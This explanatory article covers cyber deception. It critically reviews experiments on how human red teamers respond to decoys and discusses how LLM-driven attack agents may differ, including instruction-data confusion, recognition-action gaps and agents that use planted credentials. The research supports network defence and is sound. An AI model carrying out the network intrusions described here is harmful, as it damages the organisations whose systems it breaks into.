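# How human intruders and AI agents differ in their susceptibility to cyber deception

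## Cyber deception, human intruders and AI agents

Cyber deception means planting false systems, data or information on a computer network so that an intruder acts on mistaken beliefs about it. The definition in the survey *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020) also requires the deception to lead the attacker to act, or not act, in a way that helps the defence. A fake server that fools every visitor without changing what they do would not meet this definition.

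Defenders have set such traps since at least the 1980s. Most of the evidence that the traps work comes from people, particularly red teamers, professionals hired to test a network by attacking it. Attackers can now delegate the work to an agent, a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal, such as a break-in. Security engineers designed their bait around human curiosity and impatience. Whether it also works on a language model is an open question, with decent arguments on both sides.

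### A small network with bait in it

Suppose one security engineer looks after a haulage firm's forty laptops, mail server, file server and payroll database. She adds a few things that no employee needs.

The simplest is a machine called backup-02. All it does is answer when another machine contacts it and show a login page. It is a decoy, a fake asset (a machine, file, account or service) with no legitimate use. She also puts a second payroll database, full of invented salaries, beside the real one. An intruder can log in to it, run queries and copy tables, and she gets a record of every step. This is a honeypot, a decoy system that an intruder can connect to and interact with. Next, she saves a spreadsheet of "old passwords" on the file server. One login in it belongs to an account that nobody owns, and any attempt to use it sends an alert to her phone. That login is a canary, or honeytoken,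 which is a decoy credential, file or resource that raises an alert when someone uses or opens it. Last, she puts a shortcut to the fake payroll database on a few of the laptops. The shortcut is a breadcrumb, the term that *Key Terms* (2022), a glossary from the American research non-profit MITRE, uses for a lure that leads an intruder in a chosen direction.

Planted credentials and honeypots can be used together, and the idea is old. An article from Symantec (2003) describes a planted email in which a fictitious help desk sends the chief financial officer a login for the company's finance server, which is actually a honeypot. Anyone who uses that login has been reading the officer's mail. If each executive's mailbox holds a different password, the password also shows whose mail was read.

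People in the field use these words loosely. The MITRE glossary describes a honeypot as a simple, often unconvincing environment. Ferguson-Walter, a US National Security Agency researcher who has run several of the main experiments on human attackers, uses the same word for an elaborate and realistic environment in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022), and keeps "decoy" for simpler fakes. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, applies "canary" to any honeypot meant to reveal a break-in sooner. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) separates the terms by purpose, with tripwires meant to reveal an intruder and honeypots meant to let the defender study one. Anyone comparing two studies of "honeypots" should first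 check how much an intruder could do inside each.

The engineer's ordinary logs will also contain traces of an intruder, but they are hard to find. Bridges and colleagues explain that the volume and variety of log data hide a skilled attacker, and that a single entry seldom contains enough information to distinguish malicious activity from harmless activity. A login at midnight, for example, might come from a thief or from a driver checking tomorrow's rota. A login to backup-02 is easier to recognise as suspicious because nobody has any reason to log in there.

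Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder is active on the network one day in 1,000, and that midnight logins occur on half of the days with an intruder and a fifth of the days without. When the engineer sees a midnight login, the chance that an intruder is present is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.1998), or about one in 400. Now suppose that an intruder also touches the decoy, backup-02, on half of the days, but innocent touches happen on only one ordinary day in 2,000. When the engineer sees a touch, the chance is about one in two. The decoy catches no more intruders than the midnight rule does, but its alerts are more reliable because innocent touches are so rare.

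Legitimate users and software do sometimes touch decoys. Symantec warned in the same article that whoever opens a honeytoken may be a confused employee looking in the wrong place, and the engineer's own scanning software will connect to backup-02 unless she configures it not to. A day on which nobody touches the decoy is also weak evidence that no intruder is present. With the numbers above, it only cuts the chance of an intruder from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000. The evidence is even weaker if she has set up the decoy badly, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists a false sense of security among the risks of poor configuration.

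### Four effects of one decoy

"It is not enough to deploy a decoy and declare success," according to MITRE's *Starter Kit Contents*, an introduction for defenders. Defenders also need to specify what the decoy succeeded at. Bodeau and Graubart (2013) wrote a vocabulary for this in *Characterizing Effects on the Cyber Adversary*, because researchers and vendors were making claims about effects on attackers that nobody could compare. They give each effect its own definition and kind of evidence. Four of their terms are relevant to decoys.

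Detection means that the defender learns of an intruder when the intruder interacts with the bait. One interaction is enough, even if the intruder realizes a second later that backup-02 is fake and leaves.

Delay means that the intruder loses time. Someone who spends three hours copying invented salaries, then notices the mistake and finds the real database, has lost only those three hours. As evidence of delay, Bodeau and Graubart ask for a longer gap between the start of an attack and its effects. The delay is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, for instance because an alert has already gone off and the engineer is on her way.

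Diversion means that the intruder leaves real targets alone because of the decoy. For example, he copies the fake payroll table, believes he has what he came for, and goes. People claim this effect on thin evidence more often than any other, and the 2013 vocabulary is a little lax here. It defines diversion as leading the attacker away from the protected assets, but under its standard of evidence any activity aimed at the alternative target counts, even a single touch. Suppose an attacker sends 100 commands to real machines when there are no decoys, and 200 commands when there are, half of them to decoys. It would be true that decoys absorbed 50% of his commands, but the real machines still received 100. Showing diversion requires a comparison run without decoys and a count of what happened to the real machines in both runs.

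Deterrence means that the intruder gives up. Bodeau and Graubart attribute it to fear of identification or punishment, or to doubt that the attack would achieve anything. It is the hardest of the four to observe, because a thief who picks another firm after hearing that this one uses decoys leaves no record of that choice in anybody's logs.

The effects can occur together. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a manual from the American standards institute, lists decoys as a means of both misdirection and monitoring. But the effects can also occur separately, so an experiment can show one without providing evidence of another. *Perry* (2025), a framework for running deception experiments, includes measurements of how long attackers take to reach their goal, which capture delay in attacks that still succeed. A trial that stops at the first alert can demonstrate detection but not delay.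 Red teamers on a two-day contract provide poor evidence on deterrence because their client is paying them to keep going. The plan for testing layered deception in *WiP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper, is to measure changed behaviour, missed goals, and time or number of steps separately, and to include control runs without deception.

A decoy's effect may also depend on the attacker's skill. Ferguson-Walter expects less skilled intruders to waste the most time and energy on a decoy, while more skilled ones might trigger an alert or slow down to avoid triggering one.

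### How a person works through the network, and how an agent does

A red teamer at the haulage firm might start with control of one laptop and be asked to find and copy valuable data. He scans the network and gets a list of machines that answer, with the software each appears to run. He picks one that looks old or neglected, looks up a known weakness in its software and tries it. If that works, he searches the machine for passwords, uses them to log in to another machine, and begins again from there. Security people call this lateral movement. Bodeau and Graubart divide an attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to keeping a long-term presence, and note that the whole sequence can repeat inside the phase in which the attacker extends control. The attacker could encounter a decoy each time the sequence repeats.

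Much of a tester's work is judgement. An experienced tester has seen hundreds of servers and may feel that something is off about one with no recent files or users. They can also ask a colleague. Ferguson-Walter and her collaborators asked the professionals in the Tularosa Study, a large experiment on human testers, about their normal jobs. Over 70% said they usually worked in teams, and over half said a job usually lasted a week or more. An experiment that gives each tester a day or two alone therefore leaves out some of the checking and waiting that a real intrusion allows.

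An agent works in a loop. The program sends the model its context, which is all the text available to the model at that step: its instructions, its earlier output and the results from its tools. The model then produces text ending in a command, such as one to scan the network. The program runs the command, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context to the model. The loop continues until the model produces text marking the task as finished or the program reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

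On the first pass through the firm's network, the model's context holds little besides the task. A few passes later, it also includes a list of machines, with backup-02 listed like any other. The model receives information about the network only as text. A person at the keyboard may notice that a server is oddly slow to respond, but the model gets no sign of this unless the program records the timing. The defender writes part of the text the model reads, including the decoy's greeting, the spreadsheet's name and the salaries in the table. This text arrives in the same stream as the agent's instructions, which leaves room for instruction-data confusion, a language model's lack of an enforced boundary between commands it should follow and text it should only read.

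Bridges and colleagues place agents between scripted bots, which repeat a fixed attack whatever they find, and skilled humans. This ordering helps in deciding how realistic a honeypot has to be. But agents and humans also differ in several ways that have little to do with skill, so an agent shouldn't be treated as a weaker human. Most of these differences could arguably make agents either more or less susceptible to deception.

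Much cyber deception aims to tire or frustrate intruders. *Honeyquest* (2024), a paper on how enticing people find different kinds of bait, lists confusion, self-doubt, confidence, frustration and surprise among the states researchers have tracked in human attackers. A tester who has failed at the same machine all afternoon may get careless or stop. An AI agent does not get tired, so a decoy that works by wearing people down may be less effective against it. But frustration gives a person a reason to leave, while an agent may keep repeating the same futile attack until its budget runs out. Agents may also become less reliable over a long run, because models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up.

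A skilled person spends hours on an attempt, while an agent's operator pays whatever the model's provider charges for the text the model reads and writes. This is often little enough that the operator can afford to have the agent try everything. Agents should therefore touch decoys more often, but each touch should harm the attacker less. Bridges and colleagues think defenders could exploit these charges by keeping the agent busy in a honeypot while its bill grows, which they call "denial of wallet".

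Low cost also lets an attacker run many copies of an agent in parallel, which may make the attack harder to delay but easier to detect. If backup-02 delays one copy for an hour while nine others carry on, the attack as a whole may lose no time. But suppose each copy has a 20% chance of touching the firm's canary. If the copies behaved independently, the chance that at least one of ten would touch it would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they all made the same choices, it would stay at 20%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, since copies that run the same model on the same instructions are hardly independent.

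Memory can also make an agent either more or less susceptible than a person. A person who has fallen for a fake database remembers it on the next job. An agent has only its context and any notes the program keeps, so a new run without notes starts from nothing. Within a single run, it may do better than a person, because the exact output of an early scan can still be in its context to compare with a later one, unless the program has trimmed the context to save space. Starting from nothing is useful to experimenters, who can test the same agent with the same bait hundreds of times, while a particular trick can surprise a human tester only once.

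Of the differences between human intruders and AI agents, fear of being caught matters most directly for deterrence. A criminal risks prison and the loss of his tools, but a red teamer risks neither, which makes him an imperfect stand-in. An agent has nothing of its own to lose that would obviously restrain it, though it may be instructed to avoid detection. The person who launched it may be afraid enough to choose a different victim or stop the run. In that case, a decoy would deter the operator without changing how the agent behaves on the network.

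### What it means to be susceptible

Susceptibility to deception covers three things that an experimenter can measure separately. Treating them as a single trait would hide the most important disagreement about agents.

One is noticing, which means identifying the trap as a trap. For people, the evidence is what they say aloud, type to colleagues or write in a questionnaire afterwards. For agents, it is the text the model produces before each command. Both records are imperfect, because people reconstruct their suspicions after the fact and a model's written reasoning may not match whatever determined the command. False suspicion also counts, because an attacker who calls every machine a trap will be right about backup-02 without having noticed anything about it. It also matters whether the attacker was told beforehand that deception might be present (informed) or not (uninformed).

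Another question is whether the attacker acts on the decoy by opening the file, using the password or attacking the machine. Researchers can answer this fairly cleanly from logs if they compare the result with chance. If half the machines on a network are decoys, an attacker who picks at random will hit a decoy half the time.

An attacker may recognise a trap and still take the bait. A person may suspect the spreadsheet but try the login anyway, out of curiosity or because the contract rewards thoroughness. A model may write that a credential looks planted and then use it in the very next command, a pattern known as the recognition-action gap. The defender gets the same alert whether or not the attacker was fooled, but the difference matters for predicting whether better models will stop falling for bait. An agent that cannot recognise a trap needs better judgement, while one that recognises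 it and attacks anyway may need only a line in its instructions.

The remaining measure is a change in how the attacker behaves towards real targets. The attacker may be diverted from them, or may become slower and more cautious after starting to distrust everything on the network, including the real payroll database. The attacker's remarks and the number of alerts cannot show this change, so the experimenter has to run the same attack on the same network without the bait and compare what happens to the real machines.

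## The Tularosa Study of professional testers, 2019–2021

The Tularosa Study had professional red teamers attack copies of a single network, some with decoys and some without, while researchers recorded their keystrokes, screens and network traffic. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, gives an early analysis of the data. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the attacks from the same data. The dissertation and the 2021 paper disagree in places, and some of the disagreements affect the main claims.

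### One network, four groups

The study had 139 participants in 17 sessions. The researchers excluded 16 participants, mostly because of data-collection faults and a session that started late, which left 123. Each tester worked alone for a day on a private copy of an invented company's network, with 25 Windows machines and 25 Linux machines. Testers played members of an intrusion group that already had a foothold and now wanted to learn as much as it could without spoiling later operations. They had one laptop with standard attack tools and another for web searches and for sending findings to imaginary teammates.

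For 60 of the 123 testers, the network also contained 50 decoys. These answered scans almost exactly as real machines do, and some appeared to have well-known weaknesses. But they did nothing else, so every attack on a decoy failed. A failed attack is only weak evidence of a decoy, because attacks on real machines also fail often. The tester may have mistyped something, the tool may be unreliable, or a scanner may have reported a weakness that isn't there.

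About half the testers also read in their instructions that "There may be deception on the network." The testers were in four groups: 35 had neither decoys nor the warning (the control group), 28 had the warning but no decoys, 30 had decoys but no warning, and 30 had both.

The researchers considered replacing half of the 50 real machines with decoys. They added decoys instead, because a firm would do the same and because every group would then have the same 50 real machines to attack. This made the network with decoys twice as large, and Ferguson-Walter acknowledged in 2022 that some of the delay comes from having more targets. A fifth group facing 100 real machines could have shown how much of the delay this caused, but the study didn't have one.

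The study also gave testers no files to capture as proof of success, which is how hacking competitions usually keep score, because the researchers worried that such files would change how testers behaved or reveal which machines were real. The researchers therefore had to reconstruct each tester's progress from several incomplete records. Ferguson-Walter later judged that the task had been too open-ended.

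### From the first scan to stolen files

A decoy raised an alert as soon as it received a single packet of data, so one scan of the whole network could set off many alerts. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that every tester on a network with decoys triggered an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. This finding about detection is the study's strongest. It holds without a statistical test but depends on half the machines being decoys. An engineer who adds a single decoy, backup-02, to a firm with forty laptops shouldn't expect the same, because an intruder who attacks only a few chosen machines may never touch it.

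Ordinary intrusion detection software, which looks for traffic resembling known attacks, also raised more alerts when decoys were present. But when Ferguson-Walter divided each tester's alerts by the number of packets they had sent in her dissertation analysis, the difference between the control group and the group with both decoys and a warning was no longer statistically significant. Testers may therefore have triggered more alerts mainly because the decoys gave them more machines to scan.

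The next stage was choosing a target and attacking it. The most common attack was EternalBlue, an exploit (code that uses a particular weakness to get into a machine) for a flaw in Microsoft's file-sharing software. The exploit was well known at the time, and the researchers had deliberately left several real machines vulnerable to it. The table gives each group's results for this stage and later ones.

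| | Control | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful exploits reported, average per tester | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines, average per tester | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Testers who triggered such an alert | 17 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| EternalBlue success messages on screen, total | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages on screen, total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
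| Testers seen copying valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Testers with decoys on the network reported far fewer successful exploits than testers without them. They also made fewer EternalBlue attempts against real machines, and the group that had both decoys and the warning made the fewest. For the last stage, taking data, the researchers searched the screen recordings and found signs that 13 of the 63 testers without decoys and 6 of the 60 with decoys had downloaded valuable files.

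The screen messages need more careful interpretation because they show no statistically significant difference between groups, and a few testers who launched the same exploit repeatedly could account for much of the total. Ferguson-Walter's 2022 article nevertheless lists a 65% decrease in EternalBlue successes among the effects of decoys. The counts show a decrease of about 35%, from 5.3 messages per tester to 3.4. The 65% figure seems to be the share of successes that remained, misreported as the decrease.

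Using a stolen password is another sign of progress. The researchers had set up the real machines with an administrator's account, and a tester who broke into one could try that account elsewhere. According to Ferguson-Walter, 53% of the control group tried to use stolen credentials, compared with 25% of the testers who had both decoys and the warning. Because the control group had neither, this comparison can't separate the effect of the decoys from that of the warning.

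The most quoted result is how much effort testers spent on decoys. On the networks with decoys, 710 typed commands contained a decoy's address, which Ferguson-Walter and colleagues put at 52% of all commands that contained any address. They also found that 35% of packets went to decoys. Choosing targets at random would have given about 50%, so neither figure suggests that the decoys were especially attractive.

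The 52% may also be too high. The researchers report an average of 22.78 real targets per tester in these commands when decoys were present, or about 1,367 across 60 testers. The 710 decoy commands are 52% of that number, but would be only 34% of decoy and real targets combined. The simplest explanation is that the ratio of decoy to real targets was reported as a share of all targets, though the published description leaves room for other readings.

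The evidence for diversion has to come from the comparison with the networks that had no decoys. The average for real targets was 22.8 with decoys and 32.0 without, a difference of 29%. Testers also sent about 25% less data to real machines when decoys were present. By this measure, the decoys diverted some of the attack, although most of it still reached real machines.

### Why the warning sent testers looking

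On the networks with decoys, the warned testers triggered their first decoy alert sooner than the unwarned testers, after an average of 11.7 minutes compared with 20.6. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues considered whether knowing about deception might make decoys worse at delaying people, or whether the warned testers might have gone looking for the deception. They preferred the second explanation, and one participant's remark supports it: "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

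The wording of the warning probably encouraged this. It didn't specify what kind of deception to expect, where it might be, or whether there was any, so a curious tester had to look. In an earlier pilot study, the researchers told a three-person team specifically to expect decoys, and its members began more slowly. The Tularosa testers also risked nothing by setting off an alarm.

The warned testers may have been slower once they started attacking. They took 175 minutes on average to first aim their main attack tool at a real machine, against 129 minutes for unwarned testers. The p-value was .072, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the warning made no difference, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. The comparison also pools testers with and without decoys, so it doesn't show how much the warning delayed testers who faced no decoys.

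The warning about decoys made people suspicious, but it didn't make them good at telling decoys from real machines. Only one participant correctly identified any decoy, the same one who complained of wasted time, and this tester also mistook several real machines for decoys. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the tester reported. Over both days of the study, Ferguson-Walter counted "few" correct identifications and saw no sign that anyone used one to avoid later decoys.

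The warning changed how testers handled the decoys. Warned testers aimed their main attack tool at 3.4 decoys each, compared with 1.7 for unwarned testers. They also set off more of the minor alerts that come from scanning, but fewer of the serious alerts, which require repeated contact with a single machine. Eleven of the 30 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned. This difference is large, and the printed statistics for it are correct.

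Ferguson-Walter and colleagues treat both patterns as evidence that decoys work when attackers know about them. They argue that more contact means wasted effort and that fewer login attempts mean the testers had made less progress. But these were attempts to log in to decoys, and a tester who skips a decoy loses nothing. If more contact and less contact both support the hypothesis, these measures can't test it.

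Ferguson-Walter discusses the problem more openly in her dissertation, where she concedes that the login result alone would fit testers who had learned to recognise and avoid decoys. She rejects that reading because the warned testers made more mistakes about which machines were real. Perhaps they became reluctant to commit to any machine, which would explain why the group with both decoys and the warning launched so few EternalBlue attacks on real machines. The testers who got the warning without decoys launched about as many as the control group, so the reluctance may depend on seeing attacks fail for no clear reason.

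### Does belief in deception slow attackers down?

Some advocates of deception claim that attackers will slow down if they merely believe it is present. If so, a firm could slow attackers by announcing that it had decoys, without buying any. The Tularosa researchers made this claim one of their hypotheses and tested it with a group that received a warning about deception but faced no decoys.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this group and the control group. Their supporting evidence consists of remarks from testers whose networks contained no decoys. One wrote that the network "was filled with deception" and described a day of false trails, and another said successful deception had prevented any break-in.

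These testers clearly blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there, but this doesn't mean that believing in it slowed them down. Testers who would have done badly anyway might have blamed deception afterward. According to Ferguson-Walter and colleagues' 2019 paper, the end-of-day questions also explicitly asked warned testers about the nature of any deception they had found. Reading that question probably made them more likely to mention deception.

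The result isn't good evidence against the hypothesis either. Several measures differed in the predicted direction. The warning-only group reported 4.8 successful exploits per tester, compared with 8.4 in the control group, and 14% of its members copied valuable files, compared with 26%. But the two groups averaged almost the same number of EternalBlue alerts. An experiment with groups of 35 and 28 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large, so this one could easily have missed a modest slowdown.

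A more basic problem is that the warning may not have convinced testers that deception was present. At the end of the first day, the researchers scored testers' belief from 1 (definitely no deception) to 5 (definitely deception). Warned testers averaged 3.21 and unwarned testers 2.58, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .125). Decoys had a much larger effect, with testers averaging 3.60 when decoys were present and 2.19 when they were absent. The study therefore tested how attackers respond to being given a vague warning rather than how they respond when they believe it.

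The unwarned testers were also poor examples of unsuspecting attackers. Before travelling to the study, all participants received a description saying they would help measure how well defensive software worked on a simulated network, which gave them some reason to expect the machines to behave oddly.

Ferguson-Walter writes in her dissertation that the study didn't provide evidence for the value of claiming that a network uses deception when it doesn't. She attributes this to the tidiness of the simulated network. A real company's network is full of half-finished changes, forgotten machines and broken rules, which a suspicious person could mistake for traps. The Tularosa network had little of this. That's a reasonable argument for repeating the experiment on a messier network, but it's still only a prediction that the false claim would have value there.

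Senft (2023) reanalyzed over 200 gigabytes of the study's network traffic in *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*. He concluded that decoys are significantly more effective when attackers know deception is present, and that the effect seems to last. This is evidence for combining decoys with a warning, not for using a warning alone. The reanalysis isn't an independent replication, because it used data from the same testers and Ferguson-Walter was one of Senft's advisers.

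### Four proposed biases

The researchers want to know why decoys affect people, as well as how much, because knowing why could help defenders design better decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues propose four biases, or habits of judgement that cause predictable errors, as explanations. The data fit some of them better than others.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. Unwarned testers had little reason to doubt that a machine was real, so when an exploit failed, they could blame themselves or the tool and try again. The group with decoys but no warning produced nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group. Confirmation bias is the most convincing of the four proposals, although the difference in messages was not statistically significant. Retrying may also be sensible, because exploits are unreliable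 and a second attempt sometimes works.

Sunk cost is the tendency to persist with something because of the time or money already spent on it. The researchers use it to explain why the warned testers kept hunting for deception. But curiosity better explains why those testers were quicker to make contact with the decoys from the start, when they had invested little. In a clearer example from the dissertation, a tester crashed the same machine twice, announced that there would be no more attempts, and returned about two hours later to crash it again. It was the only case of sunk cost that Ferguson-Walter found in the testers' written reports.

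The self-serving bias leads people to take credit for success and to blame circumstances for failure. Testers with both decoys and the warning made the least progress, yet only 24.1% of them wrote end-of-day reports that focused mainly on failure, compared with 27.3% of the control group, which made the most progress. The warning may have given testers an excuse, so that a failed attack no longer felt like their own failure. The percentages are consistent with this, but each group had only about thirty people, so one person accounts for roughly three percentage points.

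The ambiguity effect makes people avoid options whose odds they don't know. In the group with decoys and no warning, equal numbers of testers described the network as secure and as insecure. The researchers suggest that unexplained difficulties had made the situation ambiguous. This seems to me the weakest of the four, though it would be fairer to say it needs a different experiment. A tester whose attacks keep failing has an ordinary reason to call the network secure, and may keep attacking it anyway.

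In her dissertation, Ferguson-Walter also tried counting biases in what the testers wrote. She found 60 instances in the group with decoys and the warning, and 9 in the control group. She acknowledges that the coding rules largely explain this difference. An attack on a decoy counted as confirmation bias, but the control group had no decoys to attack. Mistaking a real machine for a fake counted as a framing effect only if the tester had received the warning. The counts also depend on one person's coding.

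### Printed figures that don't fit

Some of the statistics in the 2021 paper can't be right as printed. For most comparisons, the researchers calculated a test statistic that grows as the groups differ more, then converted it into a p-value using the degrees of freedom, which in these tests equal the number of groups minus one. Anyone with the statistic and the degrees of freedom can repeat the conversion.

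| Measure | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | Printed p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the stolen administrator account | 4.48 | 1 | .0034 | .034 |
| Real machines targeted in commands | 4.58 | 1 | below .01 | .032 |
| EternalBlue alerts | 7.07 | 3 | .014 | .070 |
| Successful exploits reported | 6.48 | 3 | .011 | .090 |

The first error looks like a misplaced decimal point. The result for reported exploits is probably mislabelled, because a test statistic of 6.48 gives a p-value of .011 with one degree of freedom, which is what the test would have if the researchers had compared everyone with decoys to everyone without. The EternalBlue result is harder to explain, because its p-value of .014 doesn't match a statistic of 7.07 with either one degree of freedom or three. However, where the test statistic should be, the dissertation prints .0697, which is the p-value for 7.07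 with three degrees of freedom. The comparison across all four groups therefore seems not to have reached the usual threshold for significance.

Some averages are also wrong, or at least unexplained. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report that testers with decoys averaged 1.4 reported successful exploits, but the two groups that make up this total averaged 2.3 and 1.9. A combined average must lie between those two figures. They may have removed different outliers from different comparisons, but they don't say so. The difference in reported exploits between testers with and without decoys was only a trend in the 2020 dissertation (p = .076) but was significant by 2021.

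The 2021 paper lists nine measures as evidence that deception impedes attackers. The researchers left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so a reader can't tell how many they tried. A strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about .0056. With the recalculated figures, only the number of decoys that testers targeted meets that threshold. But that measure compares warned with unwarned testers on networks that all had decoys, so it can't show that decoys impede attackers.

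This correction is harsh because the nine measures overlap. A tester who launches fewer attacks will also type less and send less data. The overlap also means that nine results pointing the same way are not nine independent pieces of evidence. A simple count of testers, which a handful of very active ones can't distort, is more reassuring. Of the 63 testers without decoys, 27 (43%) triggered an EternalBlue alert on a real machine, compared with 14 of the 60 with decoys (23%), a difference with a p-value of about .02.

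Even this calculation assumes that each tester is an independent case. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report in the 2019 paper that they put everyone in a session into the same group when they could, to keep testers from revealing the manipulation to one another. The sessions ran over 14 months, while knowledge of exploits such as EternalBlue was spreading. Differences between sessions could therefore look like differences between groups, and the p-values probably understate the uncertainty. The overall finding that decoys hindered these testers is still likely to be correct, but the ranking of the four groups is much less certain.

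### A single day without consequences

The testers had one day on each network, far less than most would have on a normal job. On the second day, nobody received the warning, the control group met decoys for the first time, and the other three groups worked without them. The main results come from the first day only. A short deadline encourages fast, noisy scanning, which makes decoys look better at detecting intruders. It also leaves little time to work out which machines are fake, so the testers' near-total failure to identify decoys may not hold for an intruder who stays for a month.

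No defenders were watching, and nothing happened to testers who set off alarms. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues accept that real consequences would probably change how attackers behave. Because the testers were under contract, the study also provides no direct evidence on deterrence.

The participants also varied a great deal. On average, they had about four years' experience of network penetration and rated their expertise at 2.9 out of 5. Senft found that technical experience was a key factor in the variation in the data. Random assignment should spread experience across the groups, but not perfectly, because each group had only about thirty people.

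The decoys were crude, and the researchers argue that more elaborate ones would have a larger effect. This is plausible, since a decoy that lets an intruder in can waste hours of their time rather than just a few exploit attempts. But such a decoy also gives the intruder more to examine, including files nobody has edited and accounts nobody uses. The Tularosa decoys gave testers almost nothing to inspect, which may be one reason so few of them noticed anything wrong.

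## Other experiments on human attackers, from pilot studies to Honeyquest

The Tularosa decoys did little more than answer scans, and the warned testers knew only that deception might be present somewhere. Other researchers have used more elaborate bait, told attackers much more about it, or shown people bait on a screen with no network behind it. Most of their experiments are smaller than Tularosa, and some complicate its results.

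### What one team did as it learned more

Tularosa grew out of a pilot case study, which Ferguson-Walter describes in her 2022 article. An established red team of three attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart. They worked together and thought aloud while mapping the network and looking for content worth stealing.

On the first occasion they didn't know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network. They aimed 83% of their exploits at the decoys, far above chance, whereas the Tularosa testers chose decoys at about the rate expected by chance, or less. Appearance probably explains much of the difference, because the team went for the machines that looked most vulnerable. At the time, those were machines running Windows XP, which some of the decoys imitated. Repeated attempts after failures would also raise the share. But if the testers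 had chosen machines at random, they would have had to attack each decoy about 21 times as often as each real machine to reach 83%.

Before the second event, the researchers told the team about the decoys and how well they had worked. The testers still couldn't pick them out, but they stopped attacking Windows XP and moved to Windows 7, although the network had real machines and decoys running each system. The team's suspicion therefore gave the real XP machines some protection, which could be useful to a firm with an old machine it can't update or replace.

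The researchers then wondered whether the idea of deception alone could provide this protection. For the third event, they removed the decoys but told the testers that decoys were present. The testers spent a lot of time looking for them. This event led to Tularosa's warning-only group. The pilot had no control group, so it could not measure how much the search hindered the attack.

For the last event, the team received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material in advance. The testers still found decoys harder to identify than they had expected. But they knew what raised an alert, and they avoided detection by using slower, older methods and sending no packets on the network. Ferguson-Walter counts this as a win for the defence because slower attackers give defenders more time. This is only partly convincing, because defenders who get no alert don't know to use that time.

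The same three people took part every time, so practice could explain some of the apparent effect of knowledge. The pilot is evidence that attackers can change tactics in these ways, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would.

### When the machine gives false answers

*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested software that gives false answers to the commands an intruder types, rather than a decoy that the intruder has to visit.

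The participants were 59 employees of a technology company who believed they were evaluating a training video about red teaming. After the 90-minute video, they had two and a half hours to attack a small network. They had to find a machine running industrial control software, run a program on it to list its active processes, and send the list to an outside server.

For 29 of the participants, the Moonraker software interfered with five of the six steps. It added two fake machines to the list of targets and reported that failed connections to them had succeeded. The first time a participant copied the program to a real machine, it substituted a different program under the same name. It also started the program five minutes late and corrupted the results when the participant copied them back.

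In the control group, 19 of the 30 participants (63%) completed the task. Significantly fewer did so in the deception group. Shade and colleagues show that group's rate only in a chart, but their comparison of finishing times implies 28 finishers in all, so about nine of the 29 participants in the deception group (31%) finished. They took 106 minutes on average after the researchers subtracted the built-in five minutes, compared with 76 in the control group. The real delay may have been longer, because this comparison leaves out everyone whom the deception kept from finishing.

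Shade and colleagues also report that 67% of the control group's task commands succeeded, compared with 55% in the deception group (p = .013). This result is weaker than it looks, because the printed test statistic, 1.40, corresponds to a p-value of about .17. They also counted every falsely reported success as a failure, so the deception would have lowered the deception group's success rate even if nobody had behaved differently.

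The most useful finding for a defender may be that 97% of participants across both groups began with the first or last address in the list. In the deception group, these were the two decoys. Their position was enough to draw participants, so the decoys didn't need to look attractive.

Moonraker also requires more of a defender than backup-02 does, since it has to run on machines that the intruder is using. The researchers told participants not to use PowerShell, a standard Windows tool, and disabled two other commands whose output Moonraker couldn't alter. A real intruder could use all of these or bring other tools. The participants weren't typical intruders either, as 73% had no red-teaming experience. Shade and colleagues concluded from the control group's many failures that future experiments need experts.

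### How often people pick the bait

Experiments on working networks are slow and expensive, which limits how many kinds of bait researchers can compare. *Honeyquest* uses a questionnaire instead. Mario Kahlhofer and colleagues, some of whom work for the software company Dynatrace, showed people the kind of text that an attacker sees while exploring a system. Each item was a file listing, a web server's configuration file, or a record of web traffic. Participants could mark any line as something they would exploit or as a trap they would avoid, or they could leave it unmarked.

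Of the 174 items, 80 were neutral, 23 contained a real weakness, and 71 contained bait, such as a file called keys.json added to an ordinary listing. An answer counted as taking the bait if the participant put an exploit mark on the planted line, whatever else they marked. A trap mark on that line counted as recognising the bait. A participant could score well under this rule by marking everything, but this happened in only 0.19% of answers.

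Of the 47 participants, 35 were security professionals and 12 were hacking competition players. When an item contained bait, they fell for it in 37% of their answers and recognised it in 15%. They marked real weaknesses for exploitation somewhat more often, in 44% of answers.

The 37% figure is a useful baseline for comparing groups of people or types of bait, but it doesn't show that bait is especially attractive. Participants also found something to exploit in 44% of their answers about neutral items. When they put exploit marks on both bait and other lines, they marked the bait first only 36% of the time. Kahlhofer and colleagues suspect that a line's position in the text affected this order.

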